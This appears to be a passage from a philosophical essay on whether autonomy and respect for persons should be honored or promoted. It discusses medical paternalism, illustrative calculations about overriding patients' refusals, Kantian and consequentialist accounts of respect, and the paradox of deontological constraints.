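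Children raise the question of how much future autonomy should count. Feinberg thought that adults may usually restrict a child's present will when this protects the autonomy of the adult the child will become. Hirsch denies that future autonomy is more valuable than present autonomy. Norberg Wieslander and colleagues consider a child who refuses to join a study aimed at preserving cognitive function. They think it may be justifiable to override the child, but that the reasons to respect a refusal grow stronger as the child becomes more competent and better informed. They also conclude that researchers should always respect a child's dissent, which is hard to reconcile with allowing some refusals to be overridden. A promoter can accept that overriding a competent child is a greater loss, because a competent refusal is a fuller exercise of autonomy. But the loss is finite, and if the child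 has sixty years ahead of her, her future autonomy may well outweigh it.

### *Paternalism in the name of autonomy*

Manne Sjöstrand, Stefan Eriksson, Niklas Juth and Gert Helgesson examined this reasoning in medicine in their 2013 paper *Paternalism in the name of autonomy*. The paper is part of Sjöstrand's doctoral thesis, *Autonomy and decision-making capacity*, which he defended in 2014 and the university later posted online (Sjöstrand 2024). They contrast treating autonomy as a right with treating it as a value. If it is a right, a doctor must accept a competent patient's refusal of treatment. If it is a value, a doctor can argue for overruling her to protect or promote her own autonomy.

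The four philosophers divide autonomy into decision-making capacity, efficiency and authenticity. A patient has efficiency if she can carry out her decisions, and her choice is authentic if the desires behind it are really her own. A refusal can threaten any of these. A woman who refuses treatment for a brain infection may lose her capacity. A man who refuses spinal surgery may lose efficiency, because he will think as clearly as before but be able to do less of what he decides. Improving one element can also reduce another. If a drug clears a patient's thinking but leaves her too tired to work, someone promoting her autonomy has to decide how much efficiency to trade for capacity.

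Authenticity is the hardest to assess. According to Talukdar's *Ensuring Risk Awareness of Vulnerable Patients in the Post-Montgomery Era* (2020), the 2013 paper defends interventions that make sure a patient has correctly understood her information, which it calls "paternalism for the sake of authenticity". Talukdar gives the example of an English court case. Mrs. Al-Hamwi, whose first language was not English, left a consultation believing that amniocentesis, a test for problems in the fetus, carried a 75 percent risk of miscarriage. The real risk was 1 percent. She declined the test, and her son was born with disabilities that it would have detected. The judge held that clinicians must take reasonable steps to satisfy themselves that a patient has understood, but need not ensure that she has. Talukdar thinks that questioning her further would have been paternalistic until someone explained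 the reason for it, since she had reasoned her way to a decision and wanted to leave it there.

An honorer could also have questioned Mrs. Al-Hamwi, because she believed the test carried a 75 percent risk and it did not. The promoter and the honorer disagree only when the patient understands the facts and still refuses. A promoter might then claim that the refusal isn't authentic because it does not express who the patient really is. But in a later study, Sjöstrand and Juth examined several accounts of authenticity and concluded that none seems both reasonable and able to guide doctors. So a promoter who overrules an informed patient should rely on capacity or efficiency instead.

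Other writers have made broader arguments for constraining patients. Komrad (1983), in *A defence of medical paternalism*, argues that all illness diminishes autonomy, so the doctor-patient relationship necessarily involves some paternalism. If this justified overruling patients, it would justify overruling someone with a broken wrist, who can decide about her treatment perfectly well. Levy, in *Forced to be free?*, argues that psychological biases worsen patients' decisions and make it harder for them to pursue their most important goals, and that constraining the consent process would best promote their autonomy. Unlike Komrad, Levy relies on limits that doctors share with patients, and so would anyone who designs the constraints.

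### A ten-year calculation

An example with invented numbers shows how a promoter would decide. Suppose we could score from 0 to 1 how much a patient runs her own life in a given year. She has a progressive illness but is competent now, and she refuses treatment. Her doctors could force it on her, and it would take up most of the first year.

| | Year one | Each year from two to ten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
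| She refuses, and the doctors accept it | 0.8 | 0.3 | 3.5 |
| The doctors force treatment, and it works | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.3 |
| The doctors force treatment, and it fails | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.8 |

If p is the chance that the treatment works, the expected total from forcing it is:

7.3p + 2.8(1 − p) = 2.8 + 4.5p

The expected total exceeds the 3.5 from accepting her refusal when p is greater than 0.7 / 4.5, or about 16 percent. At p = 0.5 it is 5.05, a gain of 1.55. So the promoter would force treatment on a competent woman even if it was much more likely to fail than to work. An honorer accepts her refusal whether the chance of success is 16 percent or 90 percent, unless the loss reaches some threshold.

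The 16 percent threshold depends on the period. Over three years, the promoter should force the treatment only if it has more than a 70 percent chance of working. Over two years, the promoter should never force it, because even a treatment certain to work would yield 0.9, compared with 1.1 for accepting the refusal.

The promoter's choice also depends on how she measures autonomy. Hirsch, like most writers on the subject, treats autonomy as a matter of degree, but doctors usually ask only whether a patient has enough of it. Suppose the promoter counts the years in which the patient reaches some minimum score. If the minimum is 0.5, accepting the refusal yields one such year and successful treatment yields nine, so she forces treatment when the chance of success is above 11 percent. If the minimum is 0.25, the patient reaches it in all ten years when her doctors accept her refusal and in only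 nine when they don't, so the promoter leaves the patient alone even if the treatment is certain to work.

The table also assumes that failed treatment leaves the patient no worse off than she would have been without it. If being forced makes her less confident or more dependent, so that she scores 0.2 a year after a failure, the required chance of success rises to about 30 percent. Karolinska Institutet's *New thesis calls compulsory care into question* gives some reason to worry about this. It describes research by Lundahl on patients with borderline personality disorder, which found nothing to suggest that compulsory care does them more good than harm. Lundahl suspects that it is somehow toxic, perhaps because it deprives patients of their autonomy. If she is right, a promoter would usually leave these patients alone and would have little reason to favor their Ulysses contracts.

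### Who assigns the scores

To make the calculation, someone has to judge how autonomous the patient's refusal is, and the people best placed to judge are often those who want to treat her. *How Autonomy Can Legitimate Beneficial Coercion* (White, 2017) describes three ways judgments about autonomy can hide a concern for someone's welfare. People who equate respect for persons with respect for their autonomous decisions can override any decision they consider non-autonomous without admitting to paternalism. People's own values may also influence how they judge whether someone else understands enough or is free enough from pressure. Finally, people expect autonomous people to pursue their own interests, so they see a harmful choice as a failure of autonomy.

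White gives the example of a marathon runner with a damaged leg. An experimental operation has a 10 percent chance of repairing it and a 50 percent chance of leaving him in a wheelchair. Running may matter so much to him that he accepts these odds, but someone who finds his choice crazy may conclude that he cannot have understood them. The same mistake would change the ten-year calculation. If a doctor baffled by the patient's refusal scored the patient's first year at 0.3 instead of 0.8, the total for accepting the refusal would fall to 3.0, and the doctor would force treatment at any chance of success above about 4 percent.

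White also discusses a French drug trial in January 2016 that left one healthy volunteer brain-dead and others with signs of brain damage. Commentators suggested that high payments had pressured the volunteers, that nobody had explained the risks properly, or that no healthy person would autonomously agree to such a trial. White thinks a volunteer could have understood the risk and accepted it for the money. If we still want to keep him out, our reason is his well-being, and we should say so and defend it.

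White's argument is a warning about motives, but some people who say they are overruling a patient for the sake of her autonomy do have that aim. They can test their motive by asking whether they would force a treatment that made her more independent but less happy. If they wouldn't, they are probably acting for her welfare.

Someone who sincerely promotes autonomy also faces awkward conclusions, especially near the end of life. *Assisted dying in Swedish healthcare* raises the question of whether it is more important to preserve a dying patient's autonomy or to respect it. A doctor who had to preserve it could not assist a suicide or offer palliative sedation, which relieves suffering by making the patient less conscious. Some bioethicists oppose euthanasia on the ground that it destroys autonomy, but Sjöstrand and his co-authors argue in another study that this argument is untenable. The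 ten-year calculation suggests one difficulty with the argument, which is that a patient has almost no future autonomy to protect when she has only a few days left and no treatment could give her back much control over them.

### How a policy can defeat itself

The 2013 paper concludes that if autonomy is valuable, overruling someone for its sake can be justified in principle, but that a policy of permitting this may be self-defeating. Pär Segerdahl, who discussed the paper on The Ethics Blog, points out that its four authors accept their opponents' premise that autonomy is a value to promote, and then argue that such a policy would threaten it. He compares the policy to the dictatorship of the proletariat, which never liberated anyone. The argument therefore applies even to people who reject the claim account entirely.

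The policy could backfire by frightening people away from care. Suppose doctors force treatment on a hundred patients like the one in the table, with a 50 percent chance of success. The expected total gain is 155 points. Other people hear about it and stop seeing doctors. If the same treatment would have worked for half of these people, raising their scores from 0.3 to 0.8 for nine years, each of them loses 0.5 × 0.5 × 9 = 2.25 points on average. Once 69 people stay away, the policy does more harm than good.

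Nobody knows whether the real number would be near 69, but doctors do worry about the effect. In interviews with Sjöstrand and his colleagues, Swedish psychiatrists' ethical deliberations typically concerned the results of treatment and how to keep patients' long-term trust in psychiatry. The psychiatrists rarely brought up decision-making capacity when discussing compulsory treatment.

A policy can also fail because doctors are overconfident. If they believe a treatment has a 50 percent chance of working and the real figure is 10 percent, each patient they force has an expected total of 3.25, less than the 3.5 she would have had if they had accepted her refusal. The doctors will not easily discover this, since they never see how the patients they forced would have done without treatment.

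Sjöstrand concludes that, as a matter of policy, respecting autonomous decisions is the best way to promote autonomy. A promoter can accept this without changing her view of what makes acts right. Like the father in Pettit's example about a daughter's clothes, she follows a rule because following it has better results. She and the honorer would then accept the same refusals of treatment in the clinic.

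But their agreement depends on facts that vary from case to case. A law that voids slavery contracts frightens hardly anyone, so the self-defeat argument gives a promoter no reason to oppose it. The argument also has little force against a doctor who is unusually good at predicting outcomes and can overrule a single patient without anyone, including the patient, finding out. No one will avoid hospitals because of what he did. If the expected gain was large enough, a promoter has to admit that the doctor did the right thing, even if she would never want medical schools to teach it. An honorer thinks the doctor wronged his patient, even though the patient never finds out.

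## Whether respect for persons can be counted and increased

In the ten-year calculation, a promoter added up how far a patient would run her own life. Forcing treatment on her lowered the first year's score, but the calculation did not count the wrong her doctors did to her. A promoter who thinks this leaves something out could count respect itself and try to maximize it. The promoter would first have to decide what "more respect" means, since it could mean fewer violations, more respectful acts, more people with a respectful attitude, or more autonomous living.

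### Four meanings of "more respect"

Imagine two groups of a hundred people. Patrols and cameras watch the first group all day, and it has one violation in a year, when a man lies to his sister to stop her from selling her house. Nobody watches the second group. Its members are used to leaving each other's decisions alone, but three of them tell similar lies in the same year. If more respect means fewer violations, the policed group has more of it.

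This count makes sense, though it needs some conventions. A forced operation should presumably weigh more than a lie about a house, and if the patrols open thirty private letters, they add thirty violations to the group's one. The count also doesn't measure how much people have to do with each other, so a hundred hermits with no contact would have zero violations, as would an empty island.

A promoter might therefore count respectful acts, which hermits rarely have occasion to perform. But this count is easy to inflate. A surgeon needs his patient's consent once before an operation. If he wakes her every hour to ask again, he performs many more respectful acts but only makes her more tired. The proportion of respectful acts can be inflated too. If a doctor faces ten decisions that belong to his patients and overrules one patient, he acts respectfully in 90 percent of cases. If he adds ninety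 needless requests for consent and honors every answer, the proportion rises to 99 percent, although the patient he overruled is no better off.

The count goes wrong because a respectful act responds to a claim that someone has, and the doctor is creating new occasions for respect instead of meeting the claim he ignored. He can also show only so much respect on any one occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) describes the philosopher Stephen Hudson's classification, in which "directive respect" means complying with a rule, a request or a claim of right. A person either complies or doesn't, so a surgeon who has accepted a refusal can't show any more directive respect for it.

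The third count concerns attitudes. The same encyclopedia entry distinguishes respect as behavior from respect as an attitude, and gives the example of a teenager who disdains adults but is polite to her friend's parents because she wants the car. Similarly, people in the policed group leave each other alone, but perhaps only because they fear the patrols. The philosopher Joel Feinberg used the German word *Respekt* for the wary, somewhat fearful attitude that a new sailor should have toward the sea, and the Latin *observantia* for regarding someone as having a rightful claim on our conduct. The policed group may have plenty of *Respekt* for the patrols but very little *observantia* for one another.

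We can't be sure of this from the number of violations. Members of the policed group may respect each other even without the patrols, and a few members of the other group may be charming but have no qualms about lying to their sisters. To compare the groups on the third count, we would have to find out what people would do if they could get away with violations.

Still, someone could want more people to have a respectful attitude, and schools and laws probably affect how many do. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as an open question whether we should judge social and political institutions by whether they promote respect or disrespect among persons. But someone could increase the number of respectful people by disrespectful means. A headmaster might stage the humiliation of one pupil because he expects it to shock the other two hundred into treating people better. If it works,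 more people in the school will be respectful, but the headmaster will have used one child as a means of teaching the others.

The fourth count is the score from the ten-year calculation, which measures autonomous living. It is the easiest of the four to think of as a quantity, and it has the least to do with respect. A hermit may run her own life without anyone respecting her, because nobody knows she is there. The patient who lets her brother decide everything may have a low score even though everyone around her, including her brother, would do whatever she told them.

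Each of the four counts makes sense, at least roughly, and an honorer need not deny it. Whether someone who maximizes one of them is respecting anybody is a separate question, as an example about debt shows. Suppose you owe Ann $50, and instead of paying her you spend the money on a lawyer who gets three other debtors to repay $50 each to their own creditors. Unpaid debts fall by $150, when paying Ann would have reduced them by only $50. The total is meaningful, and an economist could have good reasons for wanting it lower, but you still haven't paid Ann.

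### An argument against treating respect as a quantity to promote

Several philosophers have given reasons to think that respect works in the same way. We can combine their reasons into an argument with three premises.

1. We respect a person because of something she already is, which we do not have to bring about.
2. The fitting response to something of this kind is to treat it in certain ways, and this differs from producing more of it.
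3. We owe this treatment to each person and not to a total.
4. Therefore, raising the total amount of respect is not, in itself, a way of respecting anyone.

Immanuel Kant defends the first premise in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Most ends are things that an agent wants to bring about, such as a bridge or a cure. At 4:437 (volume 4, page 437 of the standard edition), Kant describes an end that already exists. We should think of it negatively, he writes, as something we must never act against. For Kant, every rational being is an end of this kind. Parents who have a sixth child add a person to the world, but nobody would say that they have thereby shown respect for persons. A philosopher on the website AskPhilosophers makes a similar point about dignity, which on this reading of Kant is a structural feature of a good will, not a further result that a good will tries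 to achieve.

Cummiskey (2011), in *Korsgaard's Rejection of Consequentialism*, explains that Christine Korsgaard, a leading interpreter of Kant, rejects the "production conception of action", on which the function of an action is to bring something about. She grants that anyone who accepts this conception will naturally judge actions by their results and ask why anything should limit the pursuit of the best result. On her own account, an action consists of an act done for a purpose, and it is justified if that purpose is a good reason for doing that act. If a patient's health cannot be a good reason for lying to her, the lie is wrong, and it isn't puzzling that better results don't excuse it.

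The first premise may therefore depend on a large claim about what actions are. In *Against the Tyranny of Outcomes*, Paul Hurley argues that people who accept the "Standard Theory of Action" are already committed to consequentialism. This theory usually explains an action by the agent's desire for some outcome and her belief about how to get it. *Review of Paul Hurley, Against the Tyranny of Outcomes* (2026) points out that if Hurley is right, anyone who rejects consequentialism must also give up the standard theory, which Hurley is happy to do. The reviewer suspects that one could reject consequentialism for other reasons. This seems likely, since a person can want outcomes and still accept that some ways of getting them are impermissible.

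Elizabeth Anderson and T. M. Scanlon support the second premise. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Anderson argues that there are many ways of valuing things and that the right way depends on the thing. We use a hammer, admire a performance, love a child and respect a colleague. Someone who treated a colleague as a useful tool would value him in the wrong way. The *Respect* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Anderson, along with Pettit's 1989 article "Consequentialism and Respect for Persons", when it contrasts the kind of valuing that respect involves with promoting and using. Anderson also thinks that we mostly care about states of affairs because we care about the people and things in them. If so, wanting there to be "as much respect as possible" wrongly puts the state of affairs before the people in it, unless the wish comes from respect for particular people.

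Scanlon's example in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) is friendship. Betraying one friend to make several new ones would be a strange way to show that you value friendship, because a person who values it is loyal to the friends she has. The example shows that someone can understand what is being counted, succeed in increasing it, and still fail to value friendship. It doesn't show that promoting friendship is always a mistake, since a person who values it may also be glad when other people make friends, and may even start a club for lonely neighbors.

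Scanlon applies this to human life. On his theory, an act is wrong if every set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. He thinks that to respect people's value is to treat them only in ways we could justify to them. A doctor who lies to a patient would need a justification he could offer her. "It reduced the number of lies in the hospital" sounds like a poor one, though Scanlon's test doesn't automatically exclude it. If the lie would save ten lives, she might not be able to reasonably reject a principle that permits it, so Scanlon's view of respect leaves room for a threshold.

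The third premise is Darwall's point that autonomy is a claim. A woman whose surgeon deceives her has a complaint against him however well he treats his other patients, just as Ann still has a complaint against her debtor if he helps other people with their debts. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who respects one thing because it has a certain feature is committed, other things being equal, to respecting everything else that has the feature. So if the surgeon respects this patient because she can run her own life, he has to respect the next patient who can. This requires him to respect each of them, but it doesn't yet show that respect for one can be added to respect for the other.

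A defender of consequentialism can dispute any of the three premises, or accept the argument and reply that we should still want the total to be high.

### Pettit's reply

Pettit accepts the contrast between respecting a person and promoting respect, since it is an instance of his own distinction between honoring and promoting, but he denies that it settles how an agent should respond. He assumes, and continued to assume in *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability*, that an agent can promote any pattern she can honor. Kantians say agents should treat people as ends, and rights theorists say agents should respect others' rights. Everyone can understand these patterns in the same way, so everyone can ask how widely people follow them and what would make more people do so.

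He then argues that non-consequentialists have some reason to care about the answer. Suppose you judge that it is right for you to tell a patient the truth.

1. If it is right for you, it must be right for anyone in relevantly similar circumstances, because your identity makes no difference.
2. Someone who judges an act right has a reason to prefer that it be done. It would be odd to say "that was the right thing to do, and I see no reason to prefer that it happened."
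3. So you have a reason to prefer that anyone in circumstances like yours tell the truth.
4. Sometimes the best way to get this is to lie yourself, if your lie would lead several other people to be honest.

If you tell the truth anyway, you seem to give your own conduct a special importance that the first step ruled out. Pettit thinks that non-consequentialists can avoid this problem only by treating "right" somewhat like "prudent". If an investment is prudent for you, that gives you a reason to want to make it but gives me none. Similarly, an honorer could say that the rightness of your honesty gives a reason only to you. Pettit considers this a substantial drawback, though he doesn't say that it is decisive.

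One difficulty for the honoring view is that we seem to have reasons to care whether other people act rightly. Someone who heard that doctors in another city routinely lied to their patients, and saw no reason to prefer that they stop, would be missing something. But an honorer can accept this preference and deny that it justifies every means of satisfying it. Most people, for example, prefer that their neighbors be faithful to their spouses but don't think this gives them a reason to read their neighbors' mail.

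Pettit anticipates something like this. He notes that acting on a preference about how others behave often means being a "nosy parker", which offends against independent values such as being a respectful fellow citizen. He sets such cases aside to consider one value alone. This is reasonable when the pattern being promoted is helping one's children or being non-violent, but it is harder to justify when the pattern is respect, because the offense against other people is then itself a failure of respect. Pettit can count it as one more violation in the total. An honorer will answer that the person who suffers it still has a complaint of her own, whatever the total is.

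Pettit's argument gives good reason to think that respect can be counted, and that even someone committed to honoring autonomy should usually want the count to improve. It doesn't show that someone who improves the count by lying to a patient has respected that patient. Pettit doesn't need to claim this, because he can hold that an agent should promote respect even when doing so requires being disrespectful.

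### Railton's and Eggleston's consequentialist notions of respect

Other consequentialists claim, more boldly, that promoting people's good *is* a way of respecting them. Railton (1984), in *Alienation, consequentialism, and the demands of morality*, doubts that appeals to respect can resolve any fundamental dispute between consequentialists and deontologists, who believe in constraints. Deontologists take respect to require, for example, "that we not use people in certain ways", while consequentialists take it to mean that every person's good has an equal claim on us, so that we should advance it as much as possible. Deontologists can object to manipulation that consequentialists would justify, but consequentialists can object just as strongly when deontologists leave people worse off than they could have been. Railton suspects that nobody can say which notion takes respect for persons more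 seriously without begging the question.

In *Consequentialism and Respect*, Eggleston (2019) shows which assumptions are needed to get from this notion of respect to a total. He invents a character called the Respecter, who argues for act utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if it produces at least as much well-being as any alternative. She starts from the premise that morality means resolving conflicts in the way that best treats individuals respectfully. She adds that we treat someone respectfully to the extent that our decision-making aims to protect and promote her interests, and that her interests consist in her well-being.

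None of this settles what to do when people's interests conflict. Suppose widening a road would take 10 units of well-being from each of 20 residents and give 1 unit to each of 500 commuters. If we add up the gains and losses, the city should widen the road, for a net gain of 500 − 200 = 300 units. If we side with whichever individual has the most at stake, it should leave the road alone. Eggleston points out that the Respecter could adopt either rule, and he stipulates that she adopts the first, as a separate principle called "respect and additivity". He also remarks that most Kantians would not accept her use of the concept of respect. So getting from respect for each person to a sum takes an extra premise that the idea of respect doesn't supply. The premise isn't absurd, though, since someone who gave no weight to numbers would have to spare one commuter a two-hour delay instead of sparing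 a thousand commuters a delay of an hour and fifty-nine minutes each.

Cases with only one person are a better test of the consequentialist notion, because no one's interests have to be added to anyone else's. Parents who nag their middle-aged daughter into eating broccoli, having correctly worked out that she will be better off, aim at her interests as single-mindedly as the Respecter could ask. So does whoever hypnotizes Birks's political philosopher into a happy career as a tap dancer. If aiming at someone's good were enough for respect, both would be model cases of it, but they seem closer to disrespect. On autonomy, then, Railton's two notions are less evenly matched than he suggests. The consequentialist notion is an equal concern for each person's good. That concern is admirable, and deontologists sometimes lack it, but it doesn't include the idea that some decisions belong to the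 person herself.

A promoter could revise the Respecter's principle to say that we treat someone respectfully when we leave her own decisions to her. Adding up respect would then mean counting violations and trying to keep their number low. This revised Respecter would give the right verdict about the daughter, but she would still need the additivity premise. She would also face the philosopher Robert Nozick's famous objection that a constraint on what each of us may do is different from a goal of minimizing violations.

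### Cummiskey's Kantian consequentialism

David Cummiskey uses Kant's own premises against the argument. *Kantian Consequentialism* (1998), a review of his book of the same name, describes the tension he wants to resolve between believing that we should bring about the best consequences and believing that we should respect individuals. Cummiskey thinks a Kantian who takes the value of rational nature seriously should promote it. This means securing, first, the conditions people need to live as rational agents and, second, those they need to achieve their permissible ends.

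He can accept that persons are ends that already exist. A museum's curators don't paint new pictures, but in a fire they try to save as many of the old ones as they can. Things that already exist can be damaged or protected, and an agent can protect more or fewer of them. So Kant's remark at 4:437 rules out creating people as a form of respect, but it does not rule out a duty to protect as much of their autonomy as possible. Kant's word "negatively" suggests that he meant something narrower, that we must not act against a person. But earlier in the *Groundwork*, at 4:430, he says that someone who takes persons seriously as ends also tries, as far as he can, to further their ends.

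In the 2011 article, Cummiskey applies this line of thought to Korsgaard. Korsgaard argues that principles telling us to maximize some overall good cannot be basic, because they assume that the good is worth pursuing, whereas Kantian principles have to come from the form of practical reasoning itself. Cummiskey replies that this reasoning might yield certain ends. Kant thought so too, since he held that everyone must adopt her own perfection and the happiness of others as ends. Kant also held that stricter duties, such as the duty not to lie, limit the duty to pursue these ends, but Cummiskey says that Kantians tend to assume this when they need to show it.

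He adds that a consequentialist principle passes one of Kant's tests. In Korsgaard's version, the test is whether an agent would frustrate his own ends if everybody acted on his principle. The principle of making false promises to get money fails, because nobody would believe promises if everybody made false ones. The principle of promoting the good passes, since the good would presumably be better served if everybody acted on it.

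Korsgaard has another argument, about deception. If I accepted the truth only when it was useful, I would still have to tell myself the truth about whether it was useful. So truth comes before usefulness in my own case, and she thinks a principle that can't govern how I deal with myself is also unsuitable between people. Cummiskey responds that this concerns how we make decisions, not what makes acts right. He suggests that even if we start from honesty, lying to prevent further lying might be permissible, depending on whether people can share the reasons for it.

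This last qualification matters because the person who hears the lie would have to be among those who share the reasons. Perhaps she could share them if the lie kept ten people from far worse treatment, but it is less obvious that she could if it only reduced the number of ordinary lies from three to two. Cummiskey claims only that it is an open question whether Korsgaard's theory is compatible with consequentialism. His arguments show that "persons are ends in themselves" doesn't by itself yield constraints, but they don't show that it yields a requirement to maximize. A Kantian can reply that calling a person an end already means that she limits what others may choose to do, before anyone asks how to produce the best results.

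### Dean's doubts about respect for a capacity

If persons are ends because of something they already are, we should be able to say what it is. The usual answer is a capacity to reason, to choose or to act morally. Dean (2021), in *The Peculiar Idea of Respect for a Capacity*, argues that this answer gets much of its appeal from an ambiguity in the word "capacity". The word can mean a potential that someone may never realize, as in "She has the capacity to become an excellent philosopher", or a developed ability, as in "She has the capacity to write a lot of excellent papers".

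Dean thinks neither the potential to reason well nor the developed ability to do so can support equal respect for all persons. Nearly everyone has the potential, but it isn't clear why an unused potential should command profound respect. The developed ability is more impressive, but some people don't have it. Dean finds the same ambiguity in Kant, who writes at 4:435 that dignity belongs to morality and to humanity so far as it is "capable" of morality. The rest of that passage seems to be about people who actually have a good will. To show how much the difference matters, Dean describes some tropical frogs that become poisonous by eating insects in the wild. A frog raised in captivity on another diet has the same potential but is harmless, so it would not be sensible to handle the two in the same way.

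His argument matters for promotion because he thinks the natural response to a mere potential is to develop it. A professor who sees that a student could become a brilliant physicist should help her become one, and when we see that a run-down house could be a beautiful mansion, we think somebody should restore it. If people deserve respect because of an undeveloped capacity for autonomy, the obvious response is to develop that capacity, as promoters recommend. A Kantian who bases respect on capacity in this sense therefore seems to give promoters support for their view.

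But Dean also explains that a whole morality could not rest on developing potential, because it would give the wrong reason why many acts are wrong. Hurting a child may set back her moral development, which is terrible, but that isn't the main reason not to hurt her. A surgeon who deceives a patient may weaken her ability to make decisions, but he would wrong her even if being deceived made her shrewder.

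Dean does not deny that we should respect everybody, or nearly everybody. He thinks the duty could have another source, such as principles that idealized people would agree to. He reads Scanlon's theory this way, since Scanlon asks what people could *reasonably* reject, not what they actually reject. An honorer who accepted this account would give up the claim that respect responds directly to a capacity in the patient. She could still hold that the patient has standing to decide, because the agreed principles would grant the patient that standing.

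There is also a practical reason not to base someone's standing on how well she reasons. Dean mentions Ian Carter's proposal of "opacity respect", which means not looking too closely at whether particular people have the qualities that would earn them more or less respect. A doctor who respects patients in this way checks that a patient can make the decision and then stops assessing how well she reasons. Someone who promotes autonomous living has to keep assessing this to work out the total amount of autonomy.

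### Respecting someone for the sake of the total

Suppose a doctor tells his patient Ruth the truth about her scan because he has calculated that honesty with her will produce the most respect across the hospital. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, behavior expresses respect only if the agent is moved by recognizing that the other person rightly calls for it. The teenager who wanted the car fails this test, and the doctor may fail it too, because he would have had the same reason to be honest with any other patient if it had the same effect on the hospital. Timmermann (2005), in *Why Kant could not have been a utilitarian*, argues more generally that theories built on ends given in advance can't distinguish willing something as an end from willing it as a means, and so leave us only with means.

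The comparison with the teenager is a little unfair, since she wants a car and the doctor wants people, including Ruth, to be respected. He can also take the advice Pettit gives the father of the teenage daughter. If patients can tell when a doctor's honesty is strategic, he will produce more respect if he stops calculating and comes to care about each patient's right to know. He will then be respecting Ruth when he tells her the truth, even on Pettit's later view that respectful acts come from a robust commitment to offering people reasons. His belief that acts are right because they promote respect would explain why he became that sort of doctor, but it would not be his motive when he talks to Ruth.

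The promoter would still differ from an honorer if he later discovered that lying to Ruth would prevent two similar lies to other patients. An honorer might also lie to her if the stakes reached his threshold, but he would still owe her an apology, like the neighbor who breaks in to put out a fire. The promoter may be sorry about how the lie affected Ruth, but by his own criterion he acted rightly, and the fact that he deceived her in particular gives him no further reason to apologize.

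## Whether to violate one person's autonomy to prevent five violations

A doctor who wanted as much respect as possible in his hospital would lie to Ruth if this prevented two similar lies. An honorer would refuse, at least if the number of lies prevented was below some threshold, and she has to explain why. She can't say that only her own lies matter, because she thinks other doctors' lies are bad too.

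Philosophers usually discuss this problem using examples of killing. In *The Cost of Constraints* (2021), five people are each about to murder a different victim, and someone may be able to stop them by killing a sixth person. Hurley's version in *Paradox of Deontology* (2013) also covers lying. In it, one person violates another, and this starts a chain of events that prevents two other people from committing similar violations.

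Suppose a road builder needs either Omar's house or the five houses across the street. Five of the builder's agents have each prepared a lie that will trick one of the five owners into selling. Nadia, another agent, could trick Omar into selling with the same kind of lie, and the builder would then call off the other agents. She has no time to warn anyone. All six owners want to keep their homes, so the lies are equally serious. By lying to Omar, Nadia would violate one person's autonomy herself but prevent the other agents from violating the autonomy of five people.

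### The objection to refusing

The argument that Nadia should lie has three premises.

1. Deceiving an owner is bad, whoever does it.
2. The possible deceptions are equally serious, so five of them are worse than one.
3. It is irrational for someone who opposes deception to choose the outcome with more of it.
4. Therefore, Nadia should deceive Omar.

The argument relies only on the honorer's own opposition to deception, so it is harder for her to dismiss than the claim that a lie would make people happier.

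In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick described a theory built on this reasoning, which he called a "utilitarianism of rights". Under this theory, people should act to minimize the total of rights violations, weighted by seriousness. LibreTexts' *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, a textbook chapter on the book, gives the example of punishing a man you know is innocent to calm a mob that would otherwise violate the rights of more people. Nozick rejected the theory because he thought rights are side constraints on what we may do to people, so we may not violate one person's rights to protect the rights of others.

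In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Samuel Scheffler explained why defenders of constraints can't answer the objection just by naming a value that consequentialists have overlooked. McNaughton and Rawling (1998), in *On Defending Deontology*, call this problem the "consequentialist vacuum cleaner". If someone complains that consequentialists ignore respect for persons, a consequentialist can agree that disrespect is very bad and conclude that we should minimize it. She will then treat one person disrespectfully to prevent two others from being treated the same way. Scheffler found "an air of paradox" in constraints and rejected them.

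In the example, Nadia's lie is certain to work, which makes lying look better than it usually would. If the lie had only probability p of stopping the other agents, the expected number of deceptions would be 1 + 5(1 − p) = 6 − 5p if she lied and 5 if she refused. A promoter would therefore lie whenever p is greater than 1/5. If p is 25 percent, the expected number is 4.75, so a promoter would deceive Omar even though three times out of four the lie would fail and only add a sixth victim.

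A promoter might prefer a rule against such schemes, since people often overestimate their chances of success. McNaughton and Rawling call constraints of this kind "ersatz", because the reason for accepting them is their good results. An honorer wants to explain why Nadia should refuse even if everyone knows her lie would work.

### Balancing one owner against five

Nozick's own explanation starts from the fact that people often accept one harm to avoid a greater one, as when someone has a painful tooth pulled. He denies that the same reasoning applies to a group of people, because no single person both suffers the loss and receives the benefit. Omar would lose his house so that five other people could keep theirs. Nozick thinks that using Omar in this way fails to take account of the fact that "his is the only life he has".

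According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, the supposed paradox rests on the ideas that acts are wrong because of their bad results and that we can add up bad results for different people. Nozick rejects both. But the encyclopedia also suggests that he makes his opponents' position too easy to reject by assuming that they believe in a social entity that benefits from individual sacrifices. A promoter can instead say that it is rational to minimize harm, whoever suffers it. On her view, having a tooth pulled is a special case in which one person happens to suffer all the harm.

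If harms to different people can't be added together, Nadia can't justify lying to Omar by pointing to a smaller total. But this doesn't show that the lie would wrong him. For that, Nozick needs a further reason why Omar's separateness entitles him to be left alone, and according to the encyclopedia, Nozick's book contains only suggestive material for one.

Autonomy makes the need for a further reason especially clear. Suppose Nadia tricks Omar into selling but pays him enough to leave him exactly as well off as before. If a sacrifice means a net loss, he has made none. In one chapter, Nozick seems to allow people to cross some of one another's moral boundaries if they pay compensation, though he admits that a system permitting this "embodies the use of persons as means". He also saw that an argument against sacrificing one person for another wouldn't rule out "paternalist aggression", which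 is supposed to benefit its victim. Protecting Omar from losses would therefore protect his welfare but not his autonomy. To explain why the trick wrongs him even if he gets a good price, we have to add that it was up to him whether to sell.

In *Against Maximizing Act-Consequentialism* (2006), Vallentyne also appeals to the separateness of persons. He agrees that if violations were simply bad events, failing to minimize them would be irrational. But he thinks constraints protect particular people, and writes, "What matters is the respect of persons—not the respect of the constraints." He thinks each protection belongs to the person it protects, who can waive it. Omar could waive his by agreeing to sell his house to save his neighbors' homes, and then Nadia wouldn't need to trick him.

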